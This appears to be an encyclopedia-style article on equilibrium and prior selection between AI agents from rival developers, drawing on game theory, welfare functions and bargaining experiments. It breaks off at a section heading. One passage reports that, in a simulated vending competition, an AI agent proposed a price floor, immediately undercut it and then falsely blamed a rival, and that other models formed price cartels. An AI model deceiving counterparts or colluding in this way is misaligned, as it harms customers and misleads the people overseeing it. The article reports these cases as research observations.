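# Equilibrium selection and prior selection between AI systems from different developers

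## Rival developers' systems as players in one game

Equilibrium selection and prior selection are two coordination problems that arise when AI systems from different developers interact. Several stable patterns of behaviour are usually possible between two such systems, and a system that does well in one pattern may do badly against a counterpart whose training prepared it for another. The equilibrium selection problem is how to get both systems into the same pattern. The prior selection problem arises because each system starts with assumptions about the other. More than one set of assumptions is reasonable, and systems that start with different ones can end up in conflict. Clifton named both problems in *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment* (April 2020), where "multipolar" means that several actors field powerful AI and no single one is in charge.

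A small case shows the difficulty. One company's assistant books a holiday for a traveller, and another company's agent answers for the booking site. The traveller would pay up to $1,000 and the site would accept anything from $910, figures that come from a software vendor's demonstration, Cognizant's *A Deterministic Arbiter for Transactions in an Agentic Marketplace* (2026). That leaves $90 to divide. Now suppose that the first company trained its agent against copies of itself until the copies settled on an even split, a price of $955, and taught it to walk away from anything worse, because an agent that accepts every offer invites exploitation. The second company did likewise, except that its copies settled on $970, with two thirds of the gap going to the seller, who carries the risk of a cancelled room. Both policies are sensible, and in each company's own tests every negotiation closes.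 When the two agents meet, the buyer's will not go above $955, the seller's will not go below $970, and nobody gets any of the $90. (Cognizant's demonstration avoids the clash by making both sides use one piece of code, which sets the price at the midpoint.)

### The terms

A *game* is any situation, such as the booking, in which what each participant gets depends partly on what the others do. The *players* in the booking are the two agents, and each acts for a *principal*, the developer or user whose interests it serves. A *strategy* is a complete plan, such as "pay up to $955, otherwise leave". A *payoff* is what the outcome is worth to a player. At a price of $955, the traveller and the site each gain $45.

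In a *Nash equilibrium*, or equilibrium for short, no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. If the seller's agent insists on $970 and the buyer's agent will pay up to $970, neither can do better by changing its strategy alone, so the two strategies form an equilibrium. The same is true at every other price from $910 to $1,000. An outcome is *Pareto-optimal* when no change would help one player without hurting another. A failed sale is not Pareto-optimal, but any sale in that range is, since a dollar more for one side is a dollar less for the other. In a *repeated game*, the same players play the same game again and again, as when two agents haggle over a room every morning.

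A player's *type* is its private information, such as the lowest price the site would accept. A *prior* is the set of probabilities a player starts with, here about its counterpart. For example, the buyer's agent might initially put the chance that the site would accept no less than some price above $950 at one in ten. In *self-play*, a system plays with systems that trained with it, as when a company's buyer negotiates with a copy of itself in the seller's role. In *cross-play*, it plays with a system that trained separately, as happened in the failed booking.

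A neural network need not contain any list of probabilities about other players, but training gives it a way of acting towards a stranger. A network whose training partners always gave in at $955 will open at $955 and hold firm, much as a person would who was nearly certain that the other side would yield. Its "prior" can be defined as a set of probabilities that would make this behaviour a good choice. More than one set will usually fit, and the fit can be close when the network faces counterparts like those in training but poor when it faces others. The developer may never have chosen this prior deliberately, because it results from the choice of training partners, data and rewards.

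### The learning game

Clifton's step was to move the analysis up a level, from the agents to the companies that build them. Clifton and Riché (2020), in *Towards cooperation in learning games*, give the formal version. There is a *base game*, in which the agents act, collect rewards and go on learning. Above it stands the *learning game*, in which each principal makes a single move: it chooses the learning algorithm that its agent will run. Write σ₁ and σ₂ for the two choices. A learning algorithm maps everything an agent has observed so far to the settings of its policy, so σ₁ fixes how the first agent behaves now and how it will change in response to its counterpart. The payoff to principal *i* is its agent's long-run average reward,

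Vᵢ(σ₁, σ₂) = lim inf (T → ∞) of (1/T) × E[total reward to *i* over T steps],

where E is the expected value when the agents run σ₁ and σ₂. A *learning equilibrium*, a term that Brafman and Tennenholtz introduced in 2003, is a Nash equilibrium in this choice of algorithms:

V₁(σ₁′, σ₂) ≤ V₁(σ₁, σ₂) for every alternative σ₁′, and V₂(σ₁, σ₂′) ≤ V₂(σ₁, σ₂) for every alternative σ₂′.

In words, neither developer would earn more by deploying something else, given what the other has deployed. The model assumes that each agent's reward captures exactly what its principal wants. Real systems fall short of that, but the assumption separates alignment failures from coordination failures. The model is meant to show that coordination failures remain even when there are no alignment failures.

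The booking case becomes a small learning game if each company can choose between only two systems. The table shows the traveller's and the site's gains in dollars, assuming that a sale closes at the seller's asking price.

| | Seller's system asks $955 | Seller's system asks $970 |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer's system pays up to $955 | 45, 45 | 0, 0 |
| Buyer's system pays up to $970 | 45, 45 | 30, 60 |

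There are two learning equilibria, the top left cell and the bottom right cell. If the buyer's company prepares for the first and the seller's company prepares for the second, the outcome will be the top right cell.

Clifton wanted two guarantees about such games. The first is that the agents' behaviour yields an outcome that is optimal by an agreed *welfare function*, a rule that scores outcomes by combining the players' payoffs. Every principal then has grounds to accept the outcome as fair. The second is that the agents are in equilibrium, so that no principal has an incentive to deploy a different design and the arrangement holds without a court or police force. Clifton and Riché use the term *welfare-optimal learning equilibrium* for a pair of algorithms that provides both guarantees.

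The first obstacle is that a learning game generally has many equilibria, and several may score equally well on the same welfare function, so two principals who agree entirely about fairness can still deploy strategies from different equilibria. The second arises when the agents have private information. The standard solution for such games, Bayesian Nash equilibrium, requires each player to do as well as it can given its type and a prior over the others' types, and it assumes that all players share that prior. Separate training does not give the agents a shared prior. Suppose the site's agent learned in a market where high floors are common, and it expects a buyer to believe the statement "I cannot go below $960". The buyer's agent learned where high floors are rare, so it takes the statement for a bluff and leaves. If the site's agent had known that its claim would be doubted, it could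 have sent proof. When agents make threats, the same mismatch can lead one to carry out a threat that it expected never to have to execute.

Equilibrium selection and prior selection involve more than ignorance of one's partner. An agent with accurate probabilities for everything its counterpart might do could simply pick the best response. But two agents can hardly both start with such probabilities, because A's beliefs would have to cover B's beliefs about A, which cover A's beliefs about B, and so on. Game theorists usually stop this regress by assuming a common prior, which somebody then has to choose. Naming the two problems separately also makes it easier to see that developers, unlike strangers who meet by chance, can settle some of these matters before deployment. If they could settle all of them, they might as well build a single agent together, which would remove the enforcement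 problem. It is unclear how likely rival companies are to do that, and partial agreement is the case worth studying.

### Why repeated play has so many equilibria

The multiplicity follows from a family of results that game theorists call the folk theorems. Take two players and define each one's security level as the payoff it can hold on to when the other does its worst:

m₁ = min over s₂ of [max over s₁ of u₁(s₁, s₂)], and m₂ likewise with the roles exchanged,

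where s₁ and s₂ are strategies (randomised ones included) in a single round and u₁ is player 1's payoff. Call a pair of average payoffs (v₁, v₂) feasible if the players could produce it by some sequence of joint actions. The theorem for infinitely repeated games then runs: for every feasible pair with v₁ > m₁ and v₂ > m₂, there is a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game whose average payoffs are (v₁, v₂), provided that both players give enough weight to the future.

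The proof starts with a schedule of actions that produces the target payoffs. Each player follows the schedule for as long as the other does. If one player deviates, the other switches permanently to the action that holds the deviator to its security level, m. If the schedule repeats the same actions every round, a player who complies gets its target payoff, v, each round. If a player could get b in one round by cheating and puts a weight δ between 0 and 1 on the future, cheating gives it an average payoff of (1 − δ)b + δm. Complying is therefore at least as good as cheating whenever δ ≥ (b − v)/(b − m).

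The Prisoner's Dilemma shows how many equilibria repetition can add. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) uses a version in which two players who cooperate get −1 each, two who defect get −2 each, and a lone defector gets 0 while the other player gets −3. If the game is played once, mutual defection is the only equilibrium, so there is no selection problem. There is a continuum of equilibria when the game is repeated forever. The security level is −2, and steady cooperation is an equilibrium once the discount factor δ reaches (0 + 1)/(0 + 2), or one half. Patient players can also sustain an unequal equilibrium in which player 1 defects every third round and player 2 always cooperates. Their average payoffs are then about −0.67 and −1.67, and player 2 still does better than −2.

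Differences in equilibrium selection can be harmful because strategies from different equilibria may do badly against each other. In Clifton's version of Chicken, two drivers head for each other. Each gets 0 if both swerve and −10 if they crash. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1. Suppose two laboratories each train a population of systems to take turns. In the first population, the driver listed first goes straight in odd-numbered rounds and swerves in even ones, while the driver listed second does the reverse. The second population has the opposite custom. Both customs are equilibria, both average 0 for each player, and both express the same idea of fairness. But if a first driver from one population plays a second driver from the other, they crash in every odd round or every even round and both swerve in the rest, averaging −5 each. Systems that continue to learn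 might change their pattern after a few crashes, or they might treat the crashes as a breach of the schedule and begin the punishments that sustain their own equilibrium.

Tests in isolation, or with copies, would not have revealed any of this, because the two populations have identical self-play records and no amount of further self-play would distinguish them. Whether a system is safe around others depends on the whole pair or larger group, so testing it only with copies of itself leaves out the effect of a different counterpart. Even if a system has converged to an equilibrium of the base game, its counterpart may have converged to another. The folk theorem establishes which equilibria exist but not which ones training tends to reach, so it cannot be used to estimate how often real systems will clash.

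Clifton and Riché built agents intended to approach a welfare-optimal learning equilibrium. Their "learning tit-for-tat" agent trains one policy to maximise the sum of both players' rewards and another to minimise its counterpart's reward. After each episode, it runs a statistical test of whether a cooperative learning algorithm explains the counterpart's actions about as well as an unrestricted model does. If not, it punishes the counterpart for an episode. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and in a grid game about collecting coins, pairs of these agents converged on the best joint payoffs, and an opponent built to cheat whenever it expected to pass the test ended up cooperating. However, the test counts learning as cooperative only if it aims to maximise the plain sum of rewards, so a counterpart that sincerely pursued some other fair division could fail and be punished. Clifton and Riché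 therefore have the principals agree beforehand on a welfare function and a class of algorithms for maximising it.

### From a research agenda to systems in contact

The April 2020 post grew out of a wider agenda, the one with the Chicken and Prisoner's Dilemma examples, which Clifton had published that January for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation. The agenda aimed to prevent catastrophic failures of cooperation among very powerful AI systems. In it, Clifton already warned that uncoordinated equilibrium selection could end in a crash, and asked how training many agents together would affect their bargaining. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), which Clifton co-authored, placed these concerns in a general taxonomy. It separates miscoordination, where agents with the same goal fail to cooperate, from conflict, where agents with different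 goals fail to cooperate, and from collusion, where agents cooperate and should not. Mismatched equilibria can produce miscoordination or conflict. Hammond and colleagues also observe that developers build and test today's systems in isolation, and that aligning each agent with its own principal does not prevent conflict when the principals' interests diverge.

By 2026, systems from rival developers were competing in at least one regular test. Andon Labs, an AI safety testing company, runs a simulation in which several models each manage a vending machine at the same location for a simulated year and can email one another. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a round with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. According to Inc. Russia, the agents knew that their rivals were AIs but not which ones.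 GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell drinks below $2.15, won agreement, and immediately cut its own price to $2.14. Claude's water sales fell to nothing overnight, and it matched the cut the next day. GPT-5.6 Sol then complained to the simulated management that Claude had broken the deal. In folk-theorem terms, the agents had a target price but almost no punishment for undercutting it, because matching a one-cent cut costs the cheat very little compared with what it gains from a night of extra sales.

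Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) records that Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its games. Its successor, Opus 5.5, considered collusion about thirty times in the September round and rejected it every time. The change is better for the simulated customers, but it means that a rival system whose expectations came from playing Opus 5 would have an outdated prior after one model release. The models knew that they were in a simulation, and the researchers regard the runs as a set of observations too limited to rank models by reliability.

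Commerce outside simulations is at an earlier stage. In Project Deal, Anthropic's internal marketplace, 69 agents closed 186 trades in real goods, but all of them ran on Claude models, so the project could not show how one developer's agents fare with another's. Exame's *Duas IAs podem fechar um acordo sozinhas?* (2026), which reports those figures, also describes Google's Agent2Agent protocol, a standard that lets different companies' agents exchange information and coordinate tasks. A shared message format does not determine what each agent will assume about the sender. Anthropic is now consulting law firms about how insistent its agents should be in a negotiation and how far they should trust other agents, according to a Financial Times report relayed in The Insider's *Anthropic научит ИИ-агентов самостоятельно заключать сделки и разрешать споры с компаниями*.

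## When each developer trains for a different idea of fairness

The two booking agents failed to trade because one company had trained for an even split as the fair price and the other for two thirds to the seller. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) studies failures of this kind. It uses the term *normative disagreement* for cases where developers have independently trained systems for inconsistent welfare functions. The paper, which Clifton co-authored, narrows the equilibrium selection problem to games in which an appeal to fairness does not settle which equilibrium to play.

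### Where fairness can settle the choice and where it cannot

In a *pure coordination problem*, the players rank the good equilibria the same way. Suppose two players each choose B or S, and both get 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. They can still fail to match, for example because the channel between them is noisy, but neither developer has a reason to prefer one equilibrium over the other, so fairness is not at issue.

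A *bargaining problem* has several Pareto-optimal equilibria that the players rank differently. The textbook case is Bach or Stravinsky, in which two friends want to go to a concert together but prefer different composers. If both choose Bach the payoffs are (3, 2), if both choose Stravinsky they are (2, 3), and otherwise both get nothing. This version is *symmetric*, meaning that if the players can attain payoffs (a, b), they can also attain (b, a). The obvious compromise is to follow a coin toss that both can see, which gives each an expected payoff of 2.5. An *impartial* welfare function gives the same score when the players' payoffs are swapped, and no such function ranks anything above the coin toss.

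Stastny and colleagues concentrate on an asymmetric version:

| | Player 2 plays B | Player 2 plays S |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 plays B | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1 plays S | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Impartiality still rules out some claims in asymmetric games. If the two equilibria had payoffs of (15, 10) and (1, 11), player 2 could not defend the second on impartial grounds, because swapping the names turns (1, 11) into (11, 1), which is worse than (15, 10) for both players. The same test rules out neither (4, 1) nor (2, 2). Swapping the names turns (4, 1) into (1, 4), which is worse than (2, 2) for one player and better for the other. Both equilibria therefore remain defensible, and two reasonable developers may choose different ones.

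### What four fairness rules choose

Write V₁ and V₂ for the players' expected payoffs, and d₁ and d₂ for what they get if bargaining fails, which is zero here. If the players follow a shared random signal that selects B with probability *p* and S otherwise, they expect (2 + 2p, 2 − p). Four well-known welfare functions then give these answers:

| Rule | Pareto-optimal outcome it selects | Choice in the asymmetric game |
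|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | largest V₁ + V₂ | always B: (4, 1) |
| Egalitarian | largest value of the smaller of V₁ − d₁ and V₂ − d₂ | always S: (2, 2) |
| Nash | largest (V₁ − d₁) × (V₂ − d₂) | shared coin flip: (3, 1.5) |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | smallest difference between (V₁ − d₁)/(V₂ − d₂) and (max V₁ − d₁)/(max V₂ − d₂) | shared coin flip: (3, 1.5) |

The sum of payoffs is 4 + p, which is largest when the players always choose B. Player 2 never gets more than player 1, so the smaller payoff is 2 − p, which is largest when they always choose S. The Nash product, (2 + 2p)(2 − p) = 4 + 2p − 2p², peaks at 4.5 when p = ½, compared with 4 at either pure equilibrium. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives each player the same fraction of the most it could get. At p = ½ that fraction is three quarters, since player 1 gets 3 out of a possible 4 and player 2 gets 1.5 out of a possible 2.

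All four rules are impartial and select Pareto-optimal outcomes. They differ in which of three other axioms they satisfy, as small changes to the game show.

*Invariance to rescaling* requires that the choice stay the same when one player's payoffs are measured in different units. Tripling player 2's payoffs makes B worth (4, 3) and S worth (2, 6). The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules still select the coin flip. The utilitarian rule switches to S, whose total payoff is now 8 compared with 7 for B. The egalitarian rule now selects B in four rounds out of five, which gives each player an average of 3.6. In trained systems, the scale of a reward is usually an arbitrary choice by the developer. Two companies that both adopt the utilitarian rule must therefore also agree on a common scale, and each gains by overstating its own stakes.

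*Independence of irrelevant alternatives* requires that an option nobody chooses should not affect the outcome. Adding a third equilibrium that pays (0, 3) doesn't change the utilitarian, egalitarian or Nash choices, but it shifts the Kalai-Smorodinsky outcome from (3, 1.5) to (2.4, 1.8) because it raises player 2's highest possible payoff from 2 to 3.

*Resource monotonicity* requires that an improvement in the available payoffs leave nobody worse off. If player 2's payoff at S rises from 2 to 4, the utilitarian rule now selects S, and player 1's payoff drops from 4 to 2. Under the Nash rule, player 1 drops from 3 to about 2.33. The egalitarian rule meets the requirement, since both players rise from 2 to 2.8. Stastny and colleagues say the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule also has this property, but it satisfies only a weaker version, in which the player whose prospects improved must not lose. In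 this example it also selects (2.8, 2.8), so player 1 drops from 3 to 2.8.

No rule in the table satisfies all of these axioms, so two developers who have thought equally carefully about fairness can still choose different rules. If player 1's developer trains for the utilitarian rule and player 2's for the egalitarian one, player 1 plays B, player 2 plays S, and both get zero in every round. If the developers swap rules, player 1 plays S and player 2 plays B. Both still get zero, even though each system is holding out for the outcome its counterpart prefers, so the failure doesn't require greed.

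### The 2021 experiments

Stastny and colleagues trained agents in four environments. Two of them, the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, have a single obvious form of cooperation. In the Coin Game, a red and a blue player move around a grid collecting coins. A player gets 1 for picking up any coin and loses 2 whenever the other player picks up a coin of the first player's colour, so the pair does best if each leaves the other's coins alone.

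The remaining two environments are asymmetric bargaining problems. One is a repeated version of the game in the first table. In the other, a modified Coin Game, two coins appear at a time. The players can collect the "Cooperation coin" only by stepping on it together, and it benefits one of them more than the other. Only the player of the matching colour can collect the "Disagreement coin". Sharing the Cooperation coin every time gives the highest total payoff. A rule that also takes inequality into account lets the less favoured player sometimes take a Disagreement coin without retaliation.

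The agents learned by one of two methods. The first was LOLA, an algorithm that takes account of how an agent's behaviour changes what its counterpart learns, and which uses no explicit welfare function. The second, amTFT(*w*), extends an earlier algorithm called approximate Markov tit-for-tat. Like Clifton and Riché's learning tit-for-tat, it trains one policy for cooperating and another for punishing, but the cooperative policy can maximise any chosen welfare function *w*. During play it compares the rewards from the counterpart's actual move with those from a simulated cooperative move, and it switches to punishment when it detects a defection. The researchers used a utilitarian *w* and an inequity-averse one,

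w(IA) = V₁ + V₂ − β × E|e₁ − e₂|,

where e₁ and e₂ are running totals of each player's recent rewards and β sets the penalty for a gap between them.

Comparing success across these games required a common measure that did not presuppose one idea of fairness. For a pair of policies π, with π(d) standing for a complete breakdown of cooperation, the score is

max over w in W of [w(π) − w(π(d))] / [max w − w(π(d))],

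where W is the set of welfare functions in use. A score of 1 means that the pair did as well as possible by at least one of the rules, and a breakdown scores 0. The measure is lenient, since it judges each outcome by whichever rule flatters it most. A low score therefore means that the agents did badly by everyone's standard.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the ordinary Coin Game, agents trained separately cooperated about as well as agents trained together. In the two bargaining problems, scores fell slightly when separately trained agents had the same welfare function and steeply when they had different ones. The problem also arose with LOLA, where no one specifies a welfare function. In the repeated asymmetric game, different LOLA training runs converged on different Pareto-optimal outcomes, so each run did well in self-play but agents from different runs failed when paired.

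The experimental choices make the contrast look cleaner than it would be in practice. Some agents trained for the utilitarian rule in the matrix game learned the egalitarian outcome instead, and the researchers discarded them. In the modified Coin Game, LOLA produced mostly egalitarian behaviour. The researchers labelled the runs that came a little closer to the utilitarian outcome "utilitarian" for the comparison, and these caused little extra failure. They also dropped runs in which neither agent learned to pick up coins. The agents discarded from the matrix game show that a developer can train for one rule and get another, so two companies that had announced the same welfare function would still need to check what their systems had learned.

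### Agents that can change their rule

Stastny and colleagues identified two faults in the failing agents. In the matrix game, amTFT(*w*) had no way to respond to a counterpart with a different rule, so it carried on with its own. In the modified Coin Game it mistook a different idea of fairness for cheating and punished it. Their remedy is what they call a *norm-adaptive* policy, one that can play by different norms depending on what it has observed. Their version, amTFT(*W*), takes a set of acceptable welfare functions in place of one and works as follows:

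1. The agent starts with one rule from its set, at random or in order of preference.
2. It checks whether its counterpart is simply following a different welfare function. If so, it draws a new rule from its set and plays by that one.
3. If it finds an actual defection, it punishes as before.

Checking for disagreement first keeps the agent from punishing a counterpart that is being fair by another standard. In the repeated asymmetric game, coordination failed only when the two agents accepted no rule in common. If both accept the same two rules and each pick one at random each round, they match half the time, so on average they mismatch once before settling.

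Scores from the modified Coin Game show how much the change helped there:

| Rules acceptable to the agent in one seat | Other seat: utilitarian only | Other seat: inequity-averse only | Other seat: both rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian only | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Inequity-averse only | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Both rules | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

When a utilitarian agent met an inequity-averse one, the score was 0.12 in one seating and 0.92 in the other. The pair probably breaks down when the utilitarian agent is the favoured player, because it then punishes its counterpart for taking Disagreement coins. With the seats swapped, the favoured player would tolerate such coins and the other would never take any, so nothing would provoke a punishment. Different fairness rules therefore do not guarantee a breakdown, and testing a pair in only one seating could miss the problem. In the lower-scoring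 seating, giving the inequity-averse agent a second rule raised the score from 0.12 to 0.69, and giving the utilitarian agent one raised it to 0.91.

These agents had unusual advantages. Each knew its counterpart's exact rewards, had a short list of rules supplied by the researchers, and followed a hand-written procedure for switching. A commercial agent seldom knows what a deal is worth to the other side, which has reasons to misstate it.

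### What flexibility costs

An agent that accepts either rule will end up following the inequity-averse one whenever it meets an agent that accepts nothing else. A developer who expects flexible counterparts can therefore gain by deploying a rigid system. In the asymmetric game, suppose that each developer chooses between a system that insists on its favourite outcome and one that accepts both. Two flexible systems settle on B half the time and on S half the time. Leaving aside the few rounds they spend searching, the developers' average payoffs per round are:

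| | Player 2's system insists on S | Player 2's system is flexible |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1's system insists on B | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| Player 1's system is flexible | 2, 2 | 3, 1.5 |

This is a game of Chicken, in which a developer does better with a rigid system if the other's is flexible, and with a flexible system if the other's is rigid. In the two equilibria without randomising, one side is rigid and the other flexible, but the developers disagree about which side should be rigid. In the remaining equilibrium, each developer deploys a rigid system with probability one third, so one pairing in nine deadlocks. Making agents adaptable has moved the bargaining problem from the deployed systems to the companies that design them. Stastny and colleagues allow for this with higher-order norms, which are norms for choosing between norms, but developers can disagree about those as well.

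They also prove a limit on what better design can achieve when each side has trained for the rule it prefers and each rule's pair of strategies is an equilibrium. Player 1 cannot get more than 2 against an egalitarian player 2, because otherwise it would have a reason to leave the egalitarian equilibrium. By the same argument, player 2 cannot get more than 1 against a utilitarian player 1. When these strategies clash, they can therefore achieve at most (2, 1), which the pair could reach by spending a third of the rounds on B, a third on S and wasting the rest. An agent that does better against a clashing rule is no longer playing an equilibrium strategy, and some counterpart can exploit it.

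Strategies with harsh punishments can do far worse than the limit. In this game, player 1 punishes player 2 by continuing to play B, and player 2 punishes player 1 by continuing to play S. Two agents that each treat the other as a cheat would therefore stay at (0, 0) permanently.

*Welfare Diplomacy* (Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues, 2023) tested early language models in a variant of the board game Diplomacy that rewards players for keeping fewer armies than their territory would support. Most of the agents reached high joint welfare by disarming together, but players built to exploit them then did so easily. The best models tested were GPT-4 and Claude 2.0, so these results don't show how exploitable current models are.

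### Accepting unfair offers some of the time

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, described a middle course between yielding completely and refusing completely in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013). He considers agents that can read each other's source code and play four rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma. Full cooperation gives (12, 12) and constant defection gives (8, 8). You consider (12, 12) fair, but the other agent sincerely believes that (11, 13) is. If you accept (11, 13), you reward every future counterpart that adopts a self-serving view of fairness. If both of you refuse to move, you get (8, 8). Yudkowsky suggests accepting something like (10, 11). You get less than you think is fair, but the other agent also gets less than the 12 it would have received under your fair outcome,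 so it gains nothing by holding its view.

The 2013 post contains no probabilities. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Ultimatum Game*, adds them for a one-off division of $10, in which a proposer offers a split and the responder either accepts it or leaves both with nothing. A responder who considers $5 each to be fair accepts an offer of *q* below $5 with probability

p = (5 / (10 − q))^1.01.

For an offer of $4, p is about 83%. The proposer demands $6 but expects slightly less than $5, so it would have done better to offer the even split. Its expected payoff is below $5 because the exponent is greater than 1. If the exponent were exactly 1, the proposer would expect $5 whatever it demanded and would have no reason to demand less.

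The same rule would have saved some of the failed bookings. The site's agent asks $970, which would give the site $60 of the $90 gain. The traveller's agent considers $45 fair, so it accepts with probability (45/60)^1.01, or about 75%. The site's expected gain is then $44.87 and the traveller's is $22.44. If the traveller's agent had given in, the traveller would have got $30, but the site's company would have learned that demanding two thirds of the gain is profitable.

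If the site's company was asking for more than it thought was fair, losing a quarter of the sales is a deterrent. If it sincerely thinks that $970 is fair, the lost sales are simply wasted, at about $23 for each attempted booking. The traveller's agent imposes the same loss in both cases because it cannot tell them apart, and treating sincere counterparts differently would reward others for pretending to be sincere. The waste grows with the disagreement, so if the site's agent demanded $80 of the $90, about 44% of the sales would fail. The deterrent also works only if the site's company knows about the acceptance rule when it trains its agent.

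In the comments on the 2013 post, Stuart Armstrong proposed a less wasteful version in which each player receives the amount that the *other* player considers fair for it. In the four-round example, that gives (11, 12), which is better for both players than (10, 11). In the asymmetric game, it gives (2, 1), the same limit that Stastny and colleagues derived eight years later. One commenter objected that under Armstrong's scheme a player's claims affect only the other's payoff, so it has no reason to be moderate, and a little spite or noise is enough to make it claim too much. Yudkowsky's small penalty gives players a reason to be moderate. Some loss seems hard to avoid in any such scheme. The *Ultimatum Game* page cites an earlier proof by Armstrong that no bargaining solution can both stay Pareto-optimal and give agents no incentive to lie about their utility functions. *Cooperative Oracles*,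 a later formal treatment, gives each player its own "fair set", the outcomes in which it does not feel exploited.

How lenient the rule can be depends on the other agents in circulation. Suppose that most responders accept $3 out of $10 with probability 70%, so that a proposer who offers $3 expects $4.90. If more than one responder in fourteen accepts 90% of the time instead, the average return on a $3 offer rises above the $5 from an even split, and it becomes profitable to offer everyone $3. A developer who deploys a more lenient agent therefore forces other developers' agents to refuse more often to keep low offers unprofitable.

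### Do language models disagree about fairness?

The 2021 agents learned only from their rewards. Language models learn from human text, which is full of arguments about fair shares, and they can discuss a disagreement before acting on it. Models from different developers may still have different ideas of fairness. *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) had 20 models distribute tasks, which stood for paid work, among recipients of unequal ability. It measured efficiency as the return on the cost of the work and fairness as one minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. Most models favoured productivity even when this caused severe inequality, but to different degrees. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 scored 0.637 for fairness and 47.61 for efficiency, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.490 and 68.93. Different values could explain that gap, but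 not why GPT-5 in its high setting scored below Kimi K2 on both measures (0.415 and 44.26). Threats and temptations in the prompt also pushed models towards fairer allocations, so these leanings are not firm. In related tests, *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models mostly chose efficient allocations even when the payoffs were very unequal, and rarely chose equal payoffs. Human respondents chose differently. A shared bias towards efficiency would make clashes between models less likely than clashes between their users.

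In both studies the model decides alone, as a judge would. Where models have to agree with each other, the results are more encouraging than those of 2021. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026) had pairs of models divide resources for private projects, with up to five messages each before every decision. If their combined purchases exceeded the supply, both got nothing. When the models' goals conflicted most, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 mini achieved 79.8% of the best possible joint reward, compared with 63.7% for two copies of the Claude model and 68.2% for two copies of the GPT model. In the same high-conflict setting, pairs of identical models averaged 18.0% without messages and 63.2% with them. One large qualification is that Yao and colleagues generated the scenarios so that both agents had equal individual maxima and the joint optimum could favour either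 one equally. That makes each scenario close to a symmetric bargaining problem, in which all impartial rules agree. One of the four kinds of failure they identified was settling for an equal split when another allocation would have earned more in total, which two models can do without any conflict between them.

Asymmetry seems to make matters harder, though the evidence is thin. In a market game, *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) varied how much more one agent valued the outcome than the other. When the gap was small, the agents behaved symmetrically, and the one with an incentive to deviate did not. Beyond a certain gap, they switched abruptly to self-interested play. Even a symmetric conflict may be settled without any appeal to fairness. In a version of Bach or Stravinsky, *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026)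 reports that eleven of twelve pairings avoided deadlock by settling mostly or entirely on the option that favored the first player over the second, whichever model had that role. That option was also listed first, so the models may have been following the list order.

The closest thing to a dispute over principles comes from *Sharing the Road* (2026), a traffic simulation in which one language-model agent bargained for automated vehicles and another for human-driven ones over how to share the road. When both agents had aggressive objectives, they agreed in 35% of trials if the two kinds of vehicle were unequally common, but in only 6.67% if they were equally common, even though an even split seems the obvious answer in that case. When the agents had domain knowledge, the one for human drivers argued that its side needed more room because human drivers have variable reaction times and need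 larger safety buffers. One side can therefore appeal to its number of vehicles and the other to its need for space, and they disagree partly about facts. The booking dispute could also be partly factual. If the risk of a cancelled room costs the site $30, then $970 is an even split of the remaining $60, and the two companies agree about fairness but not about costs. An agent would misread such a dispute if it looked only for a different welfare function.

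Nobody appears to have repeated the 2021 design with language models, training two of them for different impartial rules and letting them bargain. *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (2026) comes close, but it studies a different problem from that of two principled agents that disagree. In its experiments, an agent that can draw on a set of ethical documents negotiates an allocation with an agent that has no such guidance, or with one that toxic prompts or biased documents have skewed.

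Current bargaining benchmarks score agents by different ideas of fairness. Yao and colleagues score the sum of rewards, as a utilitarian would. Shi and colleagues multiply efficiency by equality. *From Chats to Markets* (2026), which tests buying and selling agents on 160 tasks, checks whether contracts are close to the Pareto frontier and have a Nash product of at least 0.20. On the frontier, that means the weaker side gets at least about 28% of the gain. The models it tested reached agreement easily but seldom reached a contract that met both conditions. If one developer trained its agents for the first benchmark and a competitor trained for the third, they would build different welfare functions into their agents without having debated fairness.

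## How beliefs about the counterpart decide which equilibrium is played

Two systems that share a view of fairness, or have none, can still both get nothing, because each system's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. In the asymmetric game from the 2021 experiments, the payoffs are (4, 1) if both players choose B, (2, 2) if both choose S, and zero for each if their choices differ. If player 1 thinks player 2 will choose B with probability q, its expected payoff is 4q from B and 2(1 − q) from S, so B is better whenever q is above 1/3. If player 2 thinks player 1 will choose B with probability p, its expected payoff is p from B and 2(1 − p) from S, so B is better only when p is above 2/3.

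Two systems that both start from 50-50 therefore miscoordinate. One half is above player 1's threshold and below player 2's, so player 1 chooses B, player 2 chooses S, and both get zero. More reasoning does not help if both do the same amount. If each responds to what a 50-50 counterpart would do, player 1 switches to S and player 2 switches to B, so they still miscoordinate, and one more step returns them to their original choices. They match if one reasons exactly one step further than the other. If each belief were independently equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, the pair would match on B two times in nine, match on S two times in nine, and miscoordinate five times in nine.

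Still, a system does not need accurate probabilities. Player 1 behaves the same way at q = 0.4 as at q = 0.9. An error or a change in training matters only if it moves the belief across the threshold.

### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

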